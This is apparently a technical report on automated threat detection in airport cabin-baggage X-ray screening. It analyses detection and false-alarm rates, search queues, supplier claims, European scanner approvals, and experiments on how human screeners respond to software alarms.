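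On this account, a screener should add more to an EDS than to APID software, which relies on shape, as the screener does, and so probably misses more of the items the screener misses. An airport could estimate R(D, V) − R(D) from a test in which screeners and software judge the same bags separately. It would have to give far more weight to a miss than to a false alarm, because threats are so rare that the best policy would otherwise be to release every bag.

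The difference is also only an upper limit, because a screener may have useful information and still combine it badly with an alarm. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which teams of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

### Signal detection with two monitors

Signal detection theory describes that combination more exactly. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that the theory measures accuracy separately from bias and applies equally to a person, a machine or both together. Sorkin and Woods (1985) applied it in *Systems with Human Monitors* to settings such as flight decks and power plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor alerts a human one. A screener working with marked images has the same kind of job as the human monitor in those settings.

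The theory assumes that each image gives the observer some evidence of a threat. Images with a threat give more on average, but the two distributions overlap, so the observer has to choose a cutoff and reject everything above it. Lowering the cutoff finds more threats but also rejects more harmless bags. Accuracy is the distance between the two distributions, called d′ (unrelated to d above). It equals z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. For software with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, d′ is 1.282 + 1.645 ≈ 2.93.

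A screener who works with this software should use two cutoffs, requiring less evidence than usual to reject a bag when the software raises an alarm and more when it doesn't. This is because an alarm multiplies the odds of a threat by d/f, which is 18, while the absence of an alarm multiplies them by (1 − d)/(1 − f), or roughly one tenth. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that people move their cutoff in the right direction, but not far enough.

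The table shows how much this reduces performance for a hypothetical screener with a d′ of 2.5 who, working alone, finds 80% of threats and rejects 5% of harmless bags. It assumes that the screener's evidence is independent of the software's. "Ideal" means the best cutoffs for someone who weighs misses against false alarms as this screener did when working alone.

| What the screener does with the software's result | h1 | h0 | Combined hit rate | Combined false alarm rate |
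|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.80 | 0.80 | 80% | 5.0% |
| Follows it on a random half of the bags | 0.90 | 0.40 | 85% | 5.0% |
| Moves the cutoffs half the ideal distance | 0.92 | 0.66 | 90% | 2.4% |
| Moves the cutoffs the ideal distance | 0.98 | 0.48 | 93% | 2.1% |

The ideal screener in the last row finds fewer than half of the software's misses, although the same person working alone would find 80% of them. Requiring more evidence when there is no alarm misses some threats but avoids many searches of harmless bags, and the lower cutoff after an alarm more than makes up for the missed threats. A low h0 may therefore come from hard images, excessive reliance on the software or sensible use of it, so it is not proof of complacency.

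Real performance seems closer to the second row. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) asked participants to find knives in colour X-ray images, with and without an aid that gave its diagnosis as text and was right 93% of the time. They compared the results with several statistical models of how two judges might combine their decisions. Performance came closest to the least efficient of these, in which the person defers to the aid with a probability of 50%. It stayed about the same across three experiments that varied when the diagnosis appeared, how certain the target was and how often knives occurred.

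Under that model, a screener using operator assist follows the software on a random half of the bags, so their performance falls halfway between the software's and their own and can never beat the better of the two. In the table, the software alone has a 90% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate. This screener lowers the hit rate to 85% without reducing false alarms, so an airport would do better to search every bag that triggers an alarm. Screeners' combined accuracy with the software was about as poor as if they chose at random when to follow it, but the result does not mean that they actually do.

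Comparing arrangements at a single value of d also has a weakness, because an airport can raise d by lowering the alarm threshold. In the worked case, alarm-only viewing removes 95% of the images from the screener's workload, so an airport that adopts it could lower the threshold and have the screener view some of those images. If the software's evidence follows the bell curves of signal detection theory, letting f rise from 5% to 15% raises d from 90% to about 97%. With the first set of screener values, alarm-only viewing then stops 92% of threats, slightly more than operator assist did at the old threshold, and the screener views about 1,500 of 10,000 images.

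Operator assist would also gain from the lower threshold, reaching about 94%, but its lead would shrink from six percentage points to under two. This argument depends heavily on the bell curves. If some items give the software almost no evidence, perhaps because its training images contained nothing like them, lowering the threshold will cause many false alarms before it finds those items. The extra false alarms may also make screeners quicker to cancel correct alarms, which would lower r.

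### Adding the alarms of two systems

So far f has stood for a single false alarm rate, but European cabin baggage rules require APID software to work alongside an EDS. If the EDS raises a false alarm on 8% of harmless bags and the APID software on 5%, and the two are independent, then 1 − 0.92 × 0.95 = 12.6% of harmless bags have at least one false alarm. The figure would be 13% if the two never alarmed on the same harmless bag, and 8% if the EDS also flagged every harmless bag that the APID software flagged. Cluttered bags may well trigger both, so the real figure could be somewhat below 12.6%.

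The National Academies' *Existing and Potential Standoff Explosives Detection Techniques* (2004) describes the same problem with groups of sensors. It warns that adding identical sensors does not necessarily reduce false alarms, especially if a false alarm from any one of them becomes an alarm for the whole system. It suggests combining different types of sensor with a suitable decision rule.

Requiring alarms from both systems before acting would cut false alarms to 0.4% in this example, but it would also let nearly every knife through, because an EDS is designed to detect explosives. A checkpoint that screens for both kinds of threat therefore has to act on an alarm from either system. It can reduce the total number of alarms only by improving one of the systems or by letting a screener cancel some alarms.

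### From alarms to searches and queues

The National Research Council's *Detection of Explosives* (1993) lists the maximum acceptable false alarm rate, the required throughput and the method for resolving alarms among the inputs to designing a detection system. These belong together because whether an alarm rate is manageable depends on how long each alarm takes to resolve and how many officers are available.

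Dorton's thesis gives figures for a small American airport with two X-ray lanes and one search station. During the peak hour, from 6 to 7 a.m., about 2.7 passengers arrived per minute. Each put almost three items through the scanner on average, counting the bin for shoes and small belongings. A hand search took two to five minutes and averaged 3.5.

These figures give about 450 items an hour. The next table applies the combined false alarm rate of 12.6% to those items and assumes that screeners cancel nine in ten of the false alarms they see. For operator assist, it also assumes that they reject 3% of the harmless images that raise no alarm, as screeners did in the experiment by Huegli and colleagues when electronics stayed in bags. The last column shows how many officers would be searching without a pause, which is the number of searches multiplied by 3.5 minutes and divided by 60.

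| Arrangement | Images viewed per hour | Searches per hour | Officers fully occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator assist | 450 | 17 | 1.0 |
| Alarm-only viewing, all alarms resolved on screen | 57 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Mixed routing | 21 | 38 | 2.2 |
| Automatic clearing with direct search | 0 | 57 | 3.3 |

Two-thirds of the searches under operator assist come from bags in which the software found nothing, so viewing every image adds search time as well as viewing time. Mixed routing requires only a third fewer searches than direct search, because most of the false alarms in this example come from the EDS and screeners are not allowed to cancel those. A better EDS would therefore reduce searches under mixed routing more than better APID software would.

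No airport can staff its search tables exactly to the figures in the last column, because bags arrive at irregular intervals. The simplest queueing formula shows why. If λ passengers arrive per minute, officers search a share q of them, and one search takes S minutes on average, a single station is busy for a fraction ρ = λ·q·S of the time. The average time a passenger spends there, waiting and being searched, is S/(1 − ρ).

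At Dorton's airport, searching 5% of passengers keeps the station busy 47% of the time and takes each searched passenger 6.6 minutes. The time rises to 23 minutes at 9% and to more than an hour at 10%. Just below 11%, the formula no longer applies, because bags would arrive faster than the officer could search them and the queue would grow without limit.

The formula is too pessimistic for a short rush because it assumes that passengers keep arriving at the same rate indefinitely and that search times vary much more than they do. Dorton therefore built a computer simulation of the peak hour, in which about 161 passengers an hour got through, compared with 167 at the real checkpoint. Throughput hardly changed until officers searched more than 15% of passengers. Beyond that it fell in a straight line to 17 passengers an hour when officers searched everyone, the most one station can handle at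 3.5 minutes a search. The number of bags per passenger had almost no effect on throughput.

These limits are per passenger, but the software raises alarms per tray. If a passenger has three trays and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. At 12.6% per tray, it is 33%. So a false alarm rate that looks low in a supplier's brochure can overload a single search station if every alarm leads to a search.

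A larger simulation gave more favorable results for direct search. *A first simulation on optimizing EDS for cabin baggage screening regarding throughput* (Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2016) examined what happens when officers resolve explosives alarms with trace detection. According to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), the simulation covered 38,400 hours of screening and varied the false alarm rate over 15 levels, along with the screeners' experience and the duration of the trace test. A live trial of the same conditions would have taken about six years. CASRA explains that such questions are hard to answer with a spreadsheet because the steps affect one another. One trace test may delay nobody, or it may take an officer away from a hand search and start a backlog.

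CASRA concludes from this simulation that officers could resolve alarms on 5% of all bags at the search table without additional staff, but considers 20% impractical. The 12.6% in the example lies between the two. At Dorton's airport, by contrast, 5% of trays would already produce more than 22 searches an hour for a station that can manage 17. Much of the difference is probably due to the time each alarm takes. A swab can be much quicker than unpacking a bag, but it detects explosives and cannot resolve an alarm for a knife. Airports that plan to send weapon alarms straight to search therefore cannot simply adopt the 5% figure, and would need to measure how long officers take to find or rule out a marked blade.

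## What the software can and cannot be trusted to clear

The hit rate in these calculations applies only to the kinds of item the software covers. If the software finds 95% of those, but one in ten of the prohibited items passengers carry is of another kind, its hit rate for all prohibited items is about 0.9 × 95%, or 85.5%. When the software clears bags automatically, an item of a kind it doesn't cover leaves with the passenger unless something else in the bag sets off an alarm.

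### How the software learns what to look for

To train APID software, a supplier collects scans in which people have outlined each prohibited item and named its category. Everything outside the outlines counts as background. A neural network gives every part of a scan a score for each category, such as "knife" or "handgun". When it scores an outlined knife too low or a pen too high, the training program changes the network's settings slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a very large number of images. At the checkpoint, the software raises an alarm if any score is above a threshold.

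The software has no score for a category that the supplier left out, so it treats an object from that category as background unless the object resembles something on the list. A new model of kitchen knife will probably cause an alarm because it looks like other knives, but a hammer may not if the supplier trained the software only on guns and blades. EASA's *Assessment Report on the Relevance of the Existing Detection Requirements*, which CASRA staff wrote for the EU's aviation safety agency in 2024, warns that body scanner software may likewise raise no alarm for a threat absent from its training.

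Ten suppliers told CASRA what their software covers, and their answers varied. Six gave nearly the same long list, including metal and plastic handguns, rifles, gun parts, folding knives, blades without metal, and tools such as scissors. Beyond that, one supplier included fireworks, pepper spray and crossbows, and only some included hammers or other blunt objects. Two APID products can therefore leave different items to the screener.

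Adding a category requires new training images. Suppliers' estimates ranged from a few hundred to tens of thousands, and the number depends on how varied the items are and how much they resemble harmless ones. Scans of harmless bags are plentiful, but to get scans of weapons, someone has to pack real ones into bags. Some suppliers therefore also use synthetic images, made by merging scans of weapons into scans of harmless bags. CASRA warns that the software might then learn to recognise traces of the merging instead of the weapon. Such software could do well on test images made the same way but badly at a checkpoint.

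### Complete explosive devices

Software is hardest to train by example on improvised explosive devices because, as EASA points out, they have no typical shape. Three of the suppliers listed detonators among the items their software could detect, and an EDS responds to the explosive charge, but neither the software nor the EDS recognises a device as a whole. The undated article *Human-machine interaction in future AvSec screening* identifies this as the main gap in EDS software and says that automatic clearing requires software that can detect every category of threat.

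When an EDS misses a bomb's charge, a screener may still recognise the other parts, as happened with most of the unmarked bombs in CASRA's experiment. Automatic clearing would give up those detections. There is a good argument for automatic clearing when the EDS does find the charge, because a bomb needs a charge and the EDS then has no need to recognise the wires.

A few suppliers offered anomaly detection, in which the software learns what ordinary objects look like and raises an alarm when one looks unusual. Pangiam told CASRA that its software specialised in detecting tampering in everyday objects such as laptops. Anomaly detection might catch a device that resembles nothing in the training images, but passengers also carry repaired laptops and homemade electronics, which could cause false alarms. The published survey contains no hit rate for Pangiam's product.

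Public sources do not make clear whether coverage of complete devices has improved by 2026. The European Civil Aviation Conference's list of tested APID software, updated in July (ECAC, 2026), contains two products but gives no item categories. An airport that wants to clear bags automatically would have to ask its authority whether anyone has tested the EDS and the APID software together on complete devices.

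### What the performance figures are worth

The hit rates in CASRA's survey (above 80%, and often above 90%) and the false alarm rates (below 5% on average) are the suppliers' own claims. Only two of the ten suppliers published hit rates as numbers, and three published a false alarm rate.

| Supplier | Claimed hit rate | Claimed false alarm rate | Survey round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuctech | 85–98% for all objects | Below 5% | 2023 |
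| Rapiscan | Guns and blunt objects at least 90%, grenades at least 85%, knives at least 80% | Below 10% | 2021 |
| Smiths Detection | No number; "at least comparable to human operators" | Below 10% | 2021 |

Rapiscan and Smiths Detection did not update their answers in 2023, so their figures describe software that is now about five years old. The suppliers also chose their own test items. IDSS, for example, used 4,000 scans of bags with prohibited items and 5,000 of harmless bags. With 4,000 scans, chance would move a hit rate of 90% by less than one percentage point either way. The choice of items matters much more, because large knives in half-empty bags would give a higher hit rate than small ones in full bags. EASA published the same ranges in 2024 but took them from CASRA's survey, so this is not independent confirmation.

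Independent tests have taken place since then, but the public learns only who passed. ECAC lists SeeTrue's software on a Rapiscan and Analogic scanner and Smiths Detection's software on its own CT scanner, both at "Standard 1". The entries show that each product met a restricted requirement in a European test, without showing by how much or which product is better. Canada may eventually provide more evidence. *Beyond the Checkpoint*, from the country's airport screening authority, CATSA, describes plans for an APID trial but has no results yet.

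Academic research is more open. In *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques*, Cani, Diou and colleagues (2025) compared ten detectors on six public collections totaling about 137,000 images, because earlier studies had used different data and test procedures and often reached conflicting results. They believe detectors still need to improve before they meet the needs of working checkpoints.

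The scores from this comparison cannot be used as d because Cani and colleagues used mean average precision, a measure from image recognition. A score of 80% does not mean that the detector finds 80% of knives. To calculate the measure, researchers lower the alarm threshold step by step, record what share of the software's boxes is correct at each hit rate, and average those shares, first within each category and then across categories. In the more lenient version, a box is correct if its overlap with the true outline is at least half of the total area the two cover. The stricter version averages the results for overlap requirements from 50% to 95%.

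The measure can make a detector look worse than it would be at clearing bags. A box around half a knife may count as an error, although it would still stop the bag. The measure can also make a detector look better than it would be at an airport, where weapons are rare, because the share of correct boxes falls as harmless images become more common. Even in SIXray, a public collection known for its many harmless images, 0.85% of the million images in the full version contain a prohibited item. That is 85 times the share in the example of one bag in 10,000.

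The images also differ from those at a modern checkpoint. All six collections consist of flat images, and a third of the images come from one that contains only everyday objects, with no guns or knives. Detectors tend to do worse on images from scanners they weren't trained on, and one collection uses three scanners so that researchers can measure this loss. A detector that leads the comparison is a promising design, but an airport would still have to test the finished product on its own type of scanner.

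### Why the software misses items and raises false alarms

Suppliers repeatedly told CASRA that the software detects less when several objects lie in the same line of sight, and that many items are harder to find from certain angles. Human screeners have the same difficulties. But CASRA thinks the software probably needs less contrast than a person does, so it may be better at finding faint items.

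Size also affects detection. Suppliers reported slightly higher hit rates for guns than for knives, and one described small blades as significantly harder to detect. A single hit rate for "weapons" can obscure this difference, and it will be higher if the test set contains more guns.

False alarms come mainly from lookalikes and dense objects. Besides the pens and zips already described, suppliers mentioned flat pieces of metal that resemble knives and parts of trolley cases that resemble plastic lighters. Alarms for very dense areas make automatic clearing safer because they stop the software from clearing objects too dense to see through, but heavy, harmless items can also trigger them.

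A second view reduces overlap and orientation problems for software as it does for screeners, and CT images reduce them further. But EASA notes that CT images have lower resolution than flat ones and are often noisy, with streaks around metal. These flaws may affect thin or small objects most.

CT helps only if the software uses the third dimension. Rapiscan expected that CT would eventually outperform flat images by a wide margin, while Auxilia told CASRA that its product gained nothing from three-dimensional scans and was best suited to flat images. An airport that buys CT scanners therefore cannot assume that a given APID product will perform better on them.

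### Thresholds, updates and changing baggage

Wider coverage also causes more false alarms. If each category causes a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless bags, and the false alarms are independent, ten categories together affect 1 − 0.995¹⁰ = 4.9% of harmless bags and twenty affect 9.5%. To go from ten categories to twenty and stay near 5%, the supplier would have to improve the software or raise its thresholds. Higher thresholds reduce the hit rate for items the software already covered. An airport comparing two products by their false alarm rates should therefore check that both cover the same categories.

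The software does not learn during operation, so improvements come in new versions. IDSS said that it periodically updates its software using data from airports and submits the updates for certification, and Pangiam planned to pool data from several airports. An update can also make detection worse, because retraining changes settings that all categories share. A version that raises fewer false alarms on e-cigarettes might also miss more folding knives. Testers can discover this only if they repeat the old tests along with any new ones.

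ECAC defines approved products narrowly. Each entry gives the scanner models, algorithm version, permitted trays and concept of operations. ECAC can endorse a change to an existing entry if it finds that the change does not affect detection. The narrow definitions protect against untested updates, but airports may have to wait for a fix to a known fault.

The contents of bags change over time, even if the software stays the same. Manufacturers release new gadgets that appear in no training image, and Cani and colleagues list new kinds of threat among the main challenges for detectors. When security rules let passengers leave laptops and large bottles inside, bags become fuller and their contents overlap more, so a hit rate measured on emptier bags may no longer apply. Deliberate deception is also a risk with any image classifier, and tests on ordinary bags do not measure it.

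### Finding misses in bags that nobody views

An airport can easily monitor how often the software raises an alarm, and a sudden drop at one lane would suggest a fault. But nearly all alarms are false, so the alarm rate mostly reflects what harmless luggage looks like. It would barely change if the software stopped recognising one type of folding knife.

Having screeners view a random sample of cleared images afterwards is a very slow way to estimate the software's hit rate. In the earlier example, with a weapon in one bag in 10,000, screeners would on average have to view about 95,000 cleared images for each one that contained a missed weapon. This would take 185 hours at seven seconds per image, and they might still overlook the weapon. A random sample can reveal common problems, though, such as laptops left in bags at a lane whose EDS does not allow them.

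Test bags are much more efficient because the tester knows what is inside. If the software flags all 30 test bags containing knives, its hit rate for such knives could still plausibly be as low as 90%. After 300 bags without a miss, the lower limit is about 99%. These limits apply only to items like those in the test, so the test set has to change as new items appear. Suppliers generally planned little testing at the airport. Pangiam told CASRA that its check with sample bags took around 30 minutes, and four other suppliers considered on-site testing unnecessary.

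Searches made for other reasons can also reveal misses. If the EDS raises an explosives alarm on 8% of bags and every alarm leads to a search, officers open those bags regardless of what the APID software found. If they find a knife in a bag that raised no APID alarm, the airport can record a miss. If the software missed one weapon per 100,000 bags, these searches would reveal about one miss per 1.25 million bags screened, without any additional searches. The searched bags would not be a random sample, since cluttered bags may cause more explosives alarms and more APID misses.

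The airport could also run stored scans through a newer version of the software, or a competitor's, and ask a screener to view those on which only the second program raises an alarm. These bags are more likely to contain an item that the first program missed. The check would come too late to stop a bag and would not find items that both programs miss, but it could show that the software needs more training images of a certain type of item.

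### How Europe restricted scanners that it had approved

Europe has already had to restrict automated explosives detection that had passed its tests. The detection runs on C3 scanners, the CT machines that examine laptops and liquids inside the bag. According to Scientific American, the 100 ml limit on liquids dates from 2006, when a foiled bomb plot exposed the danger of liquid explosives, which were hard to distinguish from shampoo in flat images. Approval of C3 equipment allowed airports to drop that limit.

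In April 2024 the European Commission suspended its approval of one C3 scanner configuration. Three months later it restricted all of them, so that from 1 September 2024 airports could use the scanners to screen liquids only in containers of up to 100 ml. The scanners stayed in operation, and laptops could remain in bags. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2108* (2024) refers to technical information, validated by European states and laboratories, showing that the existing C3 configurations needed revision to improve their performance. It gives no details of the weakness.

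The Commission had originally approved the equipment based on test reports that it met the required standard. Passing laboratory tests therefore did not guarantee lasting approval, although the authorities did act once they had evidence of a problem. The regulation allowed them to lift the limit when revised configurations passed new tests.

That took most of a year. A letter to Smiths Detection, ECAC's *Explosive detection systems for cabin baggage (EDSCB)* (2025), refers to an exceptional procedure, dated March 2025, for accepting test results from outside the usual European process. Containers of up to two litres were approved in July. In *Europe’s airports issue stark warning, calling for urgent EU leadership and action* (2025), ACI EUROPE welcomed the decision but complained that the United Kingdom had recertified the same equipment three months earlier and that other manufacturers had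 no date for their tests. ACI EUROPE had an interest in speed because it represents airports that had paid for these scanners, but the delay was real. The approval covered 700 scanners in 21 member states, according to a Commission spokeswoman quoted in Observador's *Bruxelas dá luz verde a scanners para líquidos com mais de 100ml* (2025).

The equipment list that ECAC (2026) published in July shows that a scanner's liquid limit can depend on its software version. Two entries for Smiths Detection's CT scanner have the same scanner models and trays. The entry with a 2021 algorithm is still subject to the 100 ml limit, while the one with a newer algorithm may screen containers of up to two litres. Older C3 configurations from Nuctech and Rapiscan also remain limited to 100 ml.

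Passengers therefore face different rules at different airports, and even within one airport. iDNES.cz's *Konec malých lahviček* reports that Prague allows two litres only in Terminal 2. Falconer's *Shannon Airport raises hand luggage liquid limit to 2 litres* (2026) reports that Shannon, in Ireland, raised its limit to two litres in September 2026 after upgrading its equipment.

The authorities could reduce the risk from liquids by limiting passengers to smaller containers, but they have no comparable measure for knives. If they lost confidence in a version of APID software that clears bags, airports would have to return to an earlier approved version or go back to having screeners view the images. In the worked case from the previous section, going back to screeners would mean they had to view 10,000 images instead of 509, and an airport that had cut staff to match the smaller number could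 not keep all its lanes open.

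## How screeners respond to software advice

The calculations in the earlier sections depend on how often screeners accept correct alarms and how often they find threats the software missed. Experiments with working screeners have measured both. Screeners often cancelled correct alarms for explosives. They found few of the bombs the software had missed in one experiment and most in another, depending largely on how easy the bombs were to recognise. There is much less evidence on whether the software makes screeners careless.

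### Compliance, reliance and complacency

Compliance means acting on the software's alarms. Researchers measure it as the share of flagged images that the screener rejects. Reliance means treating the absence of an alarm as a sign that the bag is harmless, and researchers measure it as the share of unflagged images that the screener clears. Suppose the software flags 50 of 500 images. If the screener rejects 20 of the 50, compliance is 40%. If the screener clears 441 of the other 450, reliance is 98%.

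The compliance rate alone does not show how well a screener judges alarms. A screener who never made a mistake would accept every correct alarm and cancel every false one, so compliance would equal the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct. If three in ten alarms are correct, a screener with perfect judgement would have a compliance rate of 30%, but so could one who accepted alarms at random. Telling them apart requires separate rates for correct and false alarms. Reliance also has to be measured separately for harmless bags and bags containing bombs, because clearing an unmarked bag is right in the first case and an omission error in the second.

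The two behaviours depend on different kinds of software error. Huegli and colleagues explain that people who experience many false alarms start to ignore alarms, including correct ones, which psychologists call the cry wolf effect. Software that rarely misses a threat can cause the opposite problem, because its users see so few misses that they overlook the next one. Both conditions exist at a checkpoint, where almost every alarm is false and almost every bag without an alarm is harmless. The same screener may therefore trust the software too little when it raises an alarm and too much when it does not.

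Complacency means checking less carefully than one should because one trusts the automation. Neither rate measures it directly. One screener might search an unmarked image thoroughly and fail to recognise the bomb, while another might only glance at the image. Both clear the bag and count equally towards reliance, although only the second is complacent.

Huegli and colleagues draw on an influential 2010 account by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which treats complacency as a problem of attention. People who monitor an automated system usually have other work to do, and if the system seldom fails, they give more of their attention to that work. They then check the system less often than they should and miss some of its failures. Parasuraman and Manzey connect this with automation bias, in which people use the software's result as a shortcut instead of looking for evidence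 themselves. In their account, both experts and novices are susceptible, and someone can look straight at the evidence without taking it in.

To show this kind of complacency among screeners, an experiment would have to find that they search unmarked images less thoroughly than they would search the same images without software, and that they miss more threats as a result. Someone would still have to decide how much searching is enough, because even the ideal screener in the signal detection example found fewer of the software's misses than the same person working alone.

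### Correct alarms that screeners ignore

Hügli (also spelled Huegli), Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested 122 airport screeners in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*. The screeners searched X-ray images for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives. A simulated EDS put red frames around possible explosives, and the screeners decided whether to reject each bag. CASRA reports the results for three versions of the EDS.

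| Simulated EDS | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Positive predictive value | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to equipment then in use | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Set to raise fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Active for only a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners using the first version ignored about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives. Screeners using either of the first two versions found fewer bare explosives than the EDS had marked by itself.

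The first version raised four times as many false alarms as the third, but the two had nearly the same compliance and nearly the same share of correct alarms. The cry wolf effect therefore seems to depend more on that share than on the number of false alarms. An airport may gain little compliance by halving its false alarms if it also halves its hits.

Part of the rise in compliance from 28% to 48% with the second version probably comes from a change in the mix of correct and false alarms. The rates combine both kinds, and screeners accept correct alarms more often. If screeners always accepted 70% of correct alarms and 10% of false ones, overall compliance would be 28% when three in ten alarms were correct and 40% when half were. With these assumed rates, the mix of alarms would account for 12 of the 20 percentage points, and greater willingness to accept alarms would account for only eight.

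Screeners may have ignored some alarms on bare explosives because the material is hard to recognise, rather than because of past false alarms. CASRA reports that screeners were more confident about complete bombs and accepted more alarms on them. Reducing false alarms would help if screeners have stopped taking alarms seriously, but much less if they cannot recognise what the software has marked.

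Ignoring alarms also has an advantage. Screeners cancelled most of the first version's false alarms, so they rejected about the same share of harmless bags with all three versions. They accepted correct alarms more often than false ones.

The later experiment by Huegli and colleagues, which used bombs built into electronics, reports correct and false alarms separately. Screeners cancelled more alarms of both kinds when electronics were in bags than when they were in trays. Huegli and colleagues conclude that screeners found it harder to recognise correct alarms in the fuller images. However, a rough calculation from group averages gives a d′, the measure of accuracy from signal detection theory, of about 1.3 for both groups. This suggests that screeners distinguished correct alarms from false ones about equally well in both groups, but were less willing to reject anything when electronics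 were in bags.

Better training or clearer images might improve a screener's ability to tell correct alarms from false ones, while an instruction can change how much evidence a screener requires before rejecting a bag. Huegli and colleagues recommend an instruction to search every bag with an explosives alarm, which would remove the screener's decision altogether.

The EDS did help when electronics were in trays. Screeners who had it found more of the bombs than a group who viewed the same trays without it, although they also rejected nearly twice as many harmless images. But their hit rate was about 54%, well below the 75% that the EDS achieved alone. When electronics were in bags, the hit rate of screeners with the EDS was about 39%.

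### Alarms on the wrong object

An alarm can also draw attention away from a threat elsewhere in the image. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested whether explosives alarms on harmless objects make screeners miss guns and knives in the same bag. They recruited 112 professional screeners and analysed the results of 99. Each viewed 534 images, of which 64 contained a complete bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife.

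The simulated EDS correctly marked 48 of the bombs and raised 32 incorrect alarms. For one group of screeners, all the incorrect alarms were on bags without a threat. For another, they were all on harmless objects in bags that also held a gun or a knife. A third group received 16 of each kind.

Screeners in both groups with misplaced alarms found fewer knives, by about eight percentage points. The results for guns, which are easier to recognise, were less clear. According to Huegli and colleagues, screeners may stop searching for other items after dealing with the marked object. But the groups did not differ in response time on images with a gun or knife, so there is no sign that screeners with misplaced alarms finished sooner. Eye-tracking could show whether they looked at the knife.

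Only some of the knife images had a misplaced alarm, so the effect on those images may have been much larger than eight points. The group with only misplaced alarms had them on 16 of the 32 knife images, so a loss limited to those images would have to be about 16 points. The mixed group had them on only eight, which would imply a loss of about 32 points. Huegli and colleagues suggest that the group with only misplaced alarms learned that an incorrect alarm always meant a weapon was elsewhere in the bag. Screeners in the mixed group could not learn this rule.

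Airport screeners cannot learn it either, since almost all their false alarms are on bags without a weapon, so the effect on each affected knife could be at least as large at an airport as in the mixed group. But few knives would be affected. If the EDS raises false alarms on 8% of bags, as in the earlier example, and the hit rate for knives in those bags is 32 percentage points lower, the overall hit rate for knives falls by about 2.6 points.

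The scoring may also exaggerate the loss slightly. Screeners had to click on the suspicious object before rejecting a bag, and clicking on the wrong object did not count as finding the knife. At a checkpoint, a bag rejected for the wrong object would still go to search. This paper also recommends searching every bag with an explosives alarm.

Earlier research found larger effects. Huegli and colleagues report that in a 2005 study by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan, students searching greyscale images for knives missed most of them when the software marked something else. Professional screeners with colour images appear to be less vulnerable to misplaced alarms, though not immune.

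### Threats that the software missed

In the experiment with bombs inside electronics, screeners missed most of the unmarked bombs, including 60% of those in trays. Huegli and colleagues attribute these misses to screeners relying too much on the EDS.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. The EDS left only four bombs unmarked in each group, so one difficult image could change the average considerably. More importantly, the paper does not report how many of those four bombs screeners found without an EDS, although the comparison is possible for trays because the unaided group viewed the same ones. If unaided screeners also missed 60% of the four bombs, the EDS had no effect on the miss rate.

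Rejection rates for harmless images give a rough check, because screeners should have rejected far fewer of these images without an alarm than with one if they relied heavily on the EDS. With electronics in trays, they rejected 9% without an alarm and 13% with one. With electronics in bags, the rates were 3% and 8%. In signal detection terms, the alarm moved their cutoff for rejecting an image by 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations, while the ideal shift for someone with a d′ of 1.3 using this EDS would be about 2.6.

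This comparison is imperfect because all the false alarms were on images with electronics, while some unmarked images contained none. Screeners may also have rejected some images because they suspected a gun or knife. Still, the comparison suggests that screeners paid too little attention to the software's result, both when it marked an image and when it didn't. Many of the unmarked bombs were probably very hard to see.

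The experiment with misplaced alarms supports this explanation. Its bombs were not built into electronics, and screeners found 90% to 93% of them, depending on the group, although the EDS had marked only 75%. Even if they accepted every correct alarm, they must have found at least 60% of the unmarked bombs in the group with the lowest hit rate and at least 72% in the group with the highest. These screeners could also have relied too much on the EDS, but the wires and detonators were easier to recognise.

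Both papers argue that their screeners were not complacent. Huegli and colleagues note that screeners cancelled most of the false alarms, so they did not accept alarms blindly. The 2025 paper adds that screeners cannot become complacent when only 48 of 80 alarms are correct. Both arguments concern images with an alarm. A screener might examine every marked object critically and still only glance at unmarked images, especially if the software has rarely missed anything. How screeners handle alarms is therefore weak evidence of how carefully they search unmarked images.

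CASRA has run a more direct test of APID software, an eye-tracking experiment to find out how much the software helps when it marks a threat correctly, whether screeners do worse when it misses one, and whether they concentrate less when using it. Eye-tracking can show how long a screener looked at a threat. If screeners looked straight at an unmarked knife and cleared the bag, they probably failed to recognise it. If they never looked at it, but other screeners without the software did, that would be good evidence of complacency. CASRA has announced that it will share the results after analysing the data.

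The lack of such results is a serious gap, because most of the experiments described so far concern explosives. Screeners know they are poor at judging materials and might reasonably leave that to an EDS. APID software looks for guns and knives, which screeners have been trained to find themselves. They might trust their own judgement more, or feel the software has taken over the part of the job they know best.

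### Professionals, novices and different kinds of cue

Chavaillaz and colleagues tested an aid for detecting guns and knives. They compared 30 certified screeners with 31 students, one of whom they excluded for poor performance. Only half of each group had the aid. Participants viewed 265 greyscale images and had up to 20 seconds for each.

Those with the aid could switch at any time between no help, an indirect cue (a red frame around the whole bag with the word "Target"), and a direct cue (a frame around the suspicious object). The aid never missed a bag with a weapon, but it sometimes raised a false alarm or marked the wrong object.

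| Group | d′ without the aid | d′ with the aid | Weapons correctly located without the aid | Weapons correctly located with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 2.29 | 2.33 | 74% | 78% |
| Students | 1.15 | 1.49 | 42% | 57% |

The aid improved the students' accuracy but did not significantly change the screeners'. Even with the aid, the students were much less accurate than screeners without it. Results with students may therefore not apply to airports.

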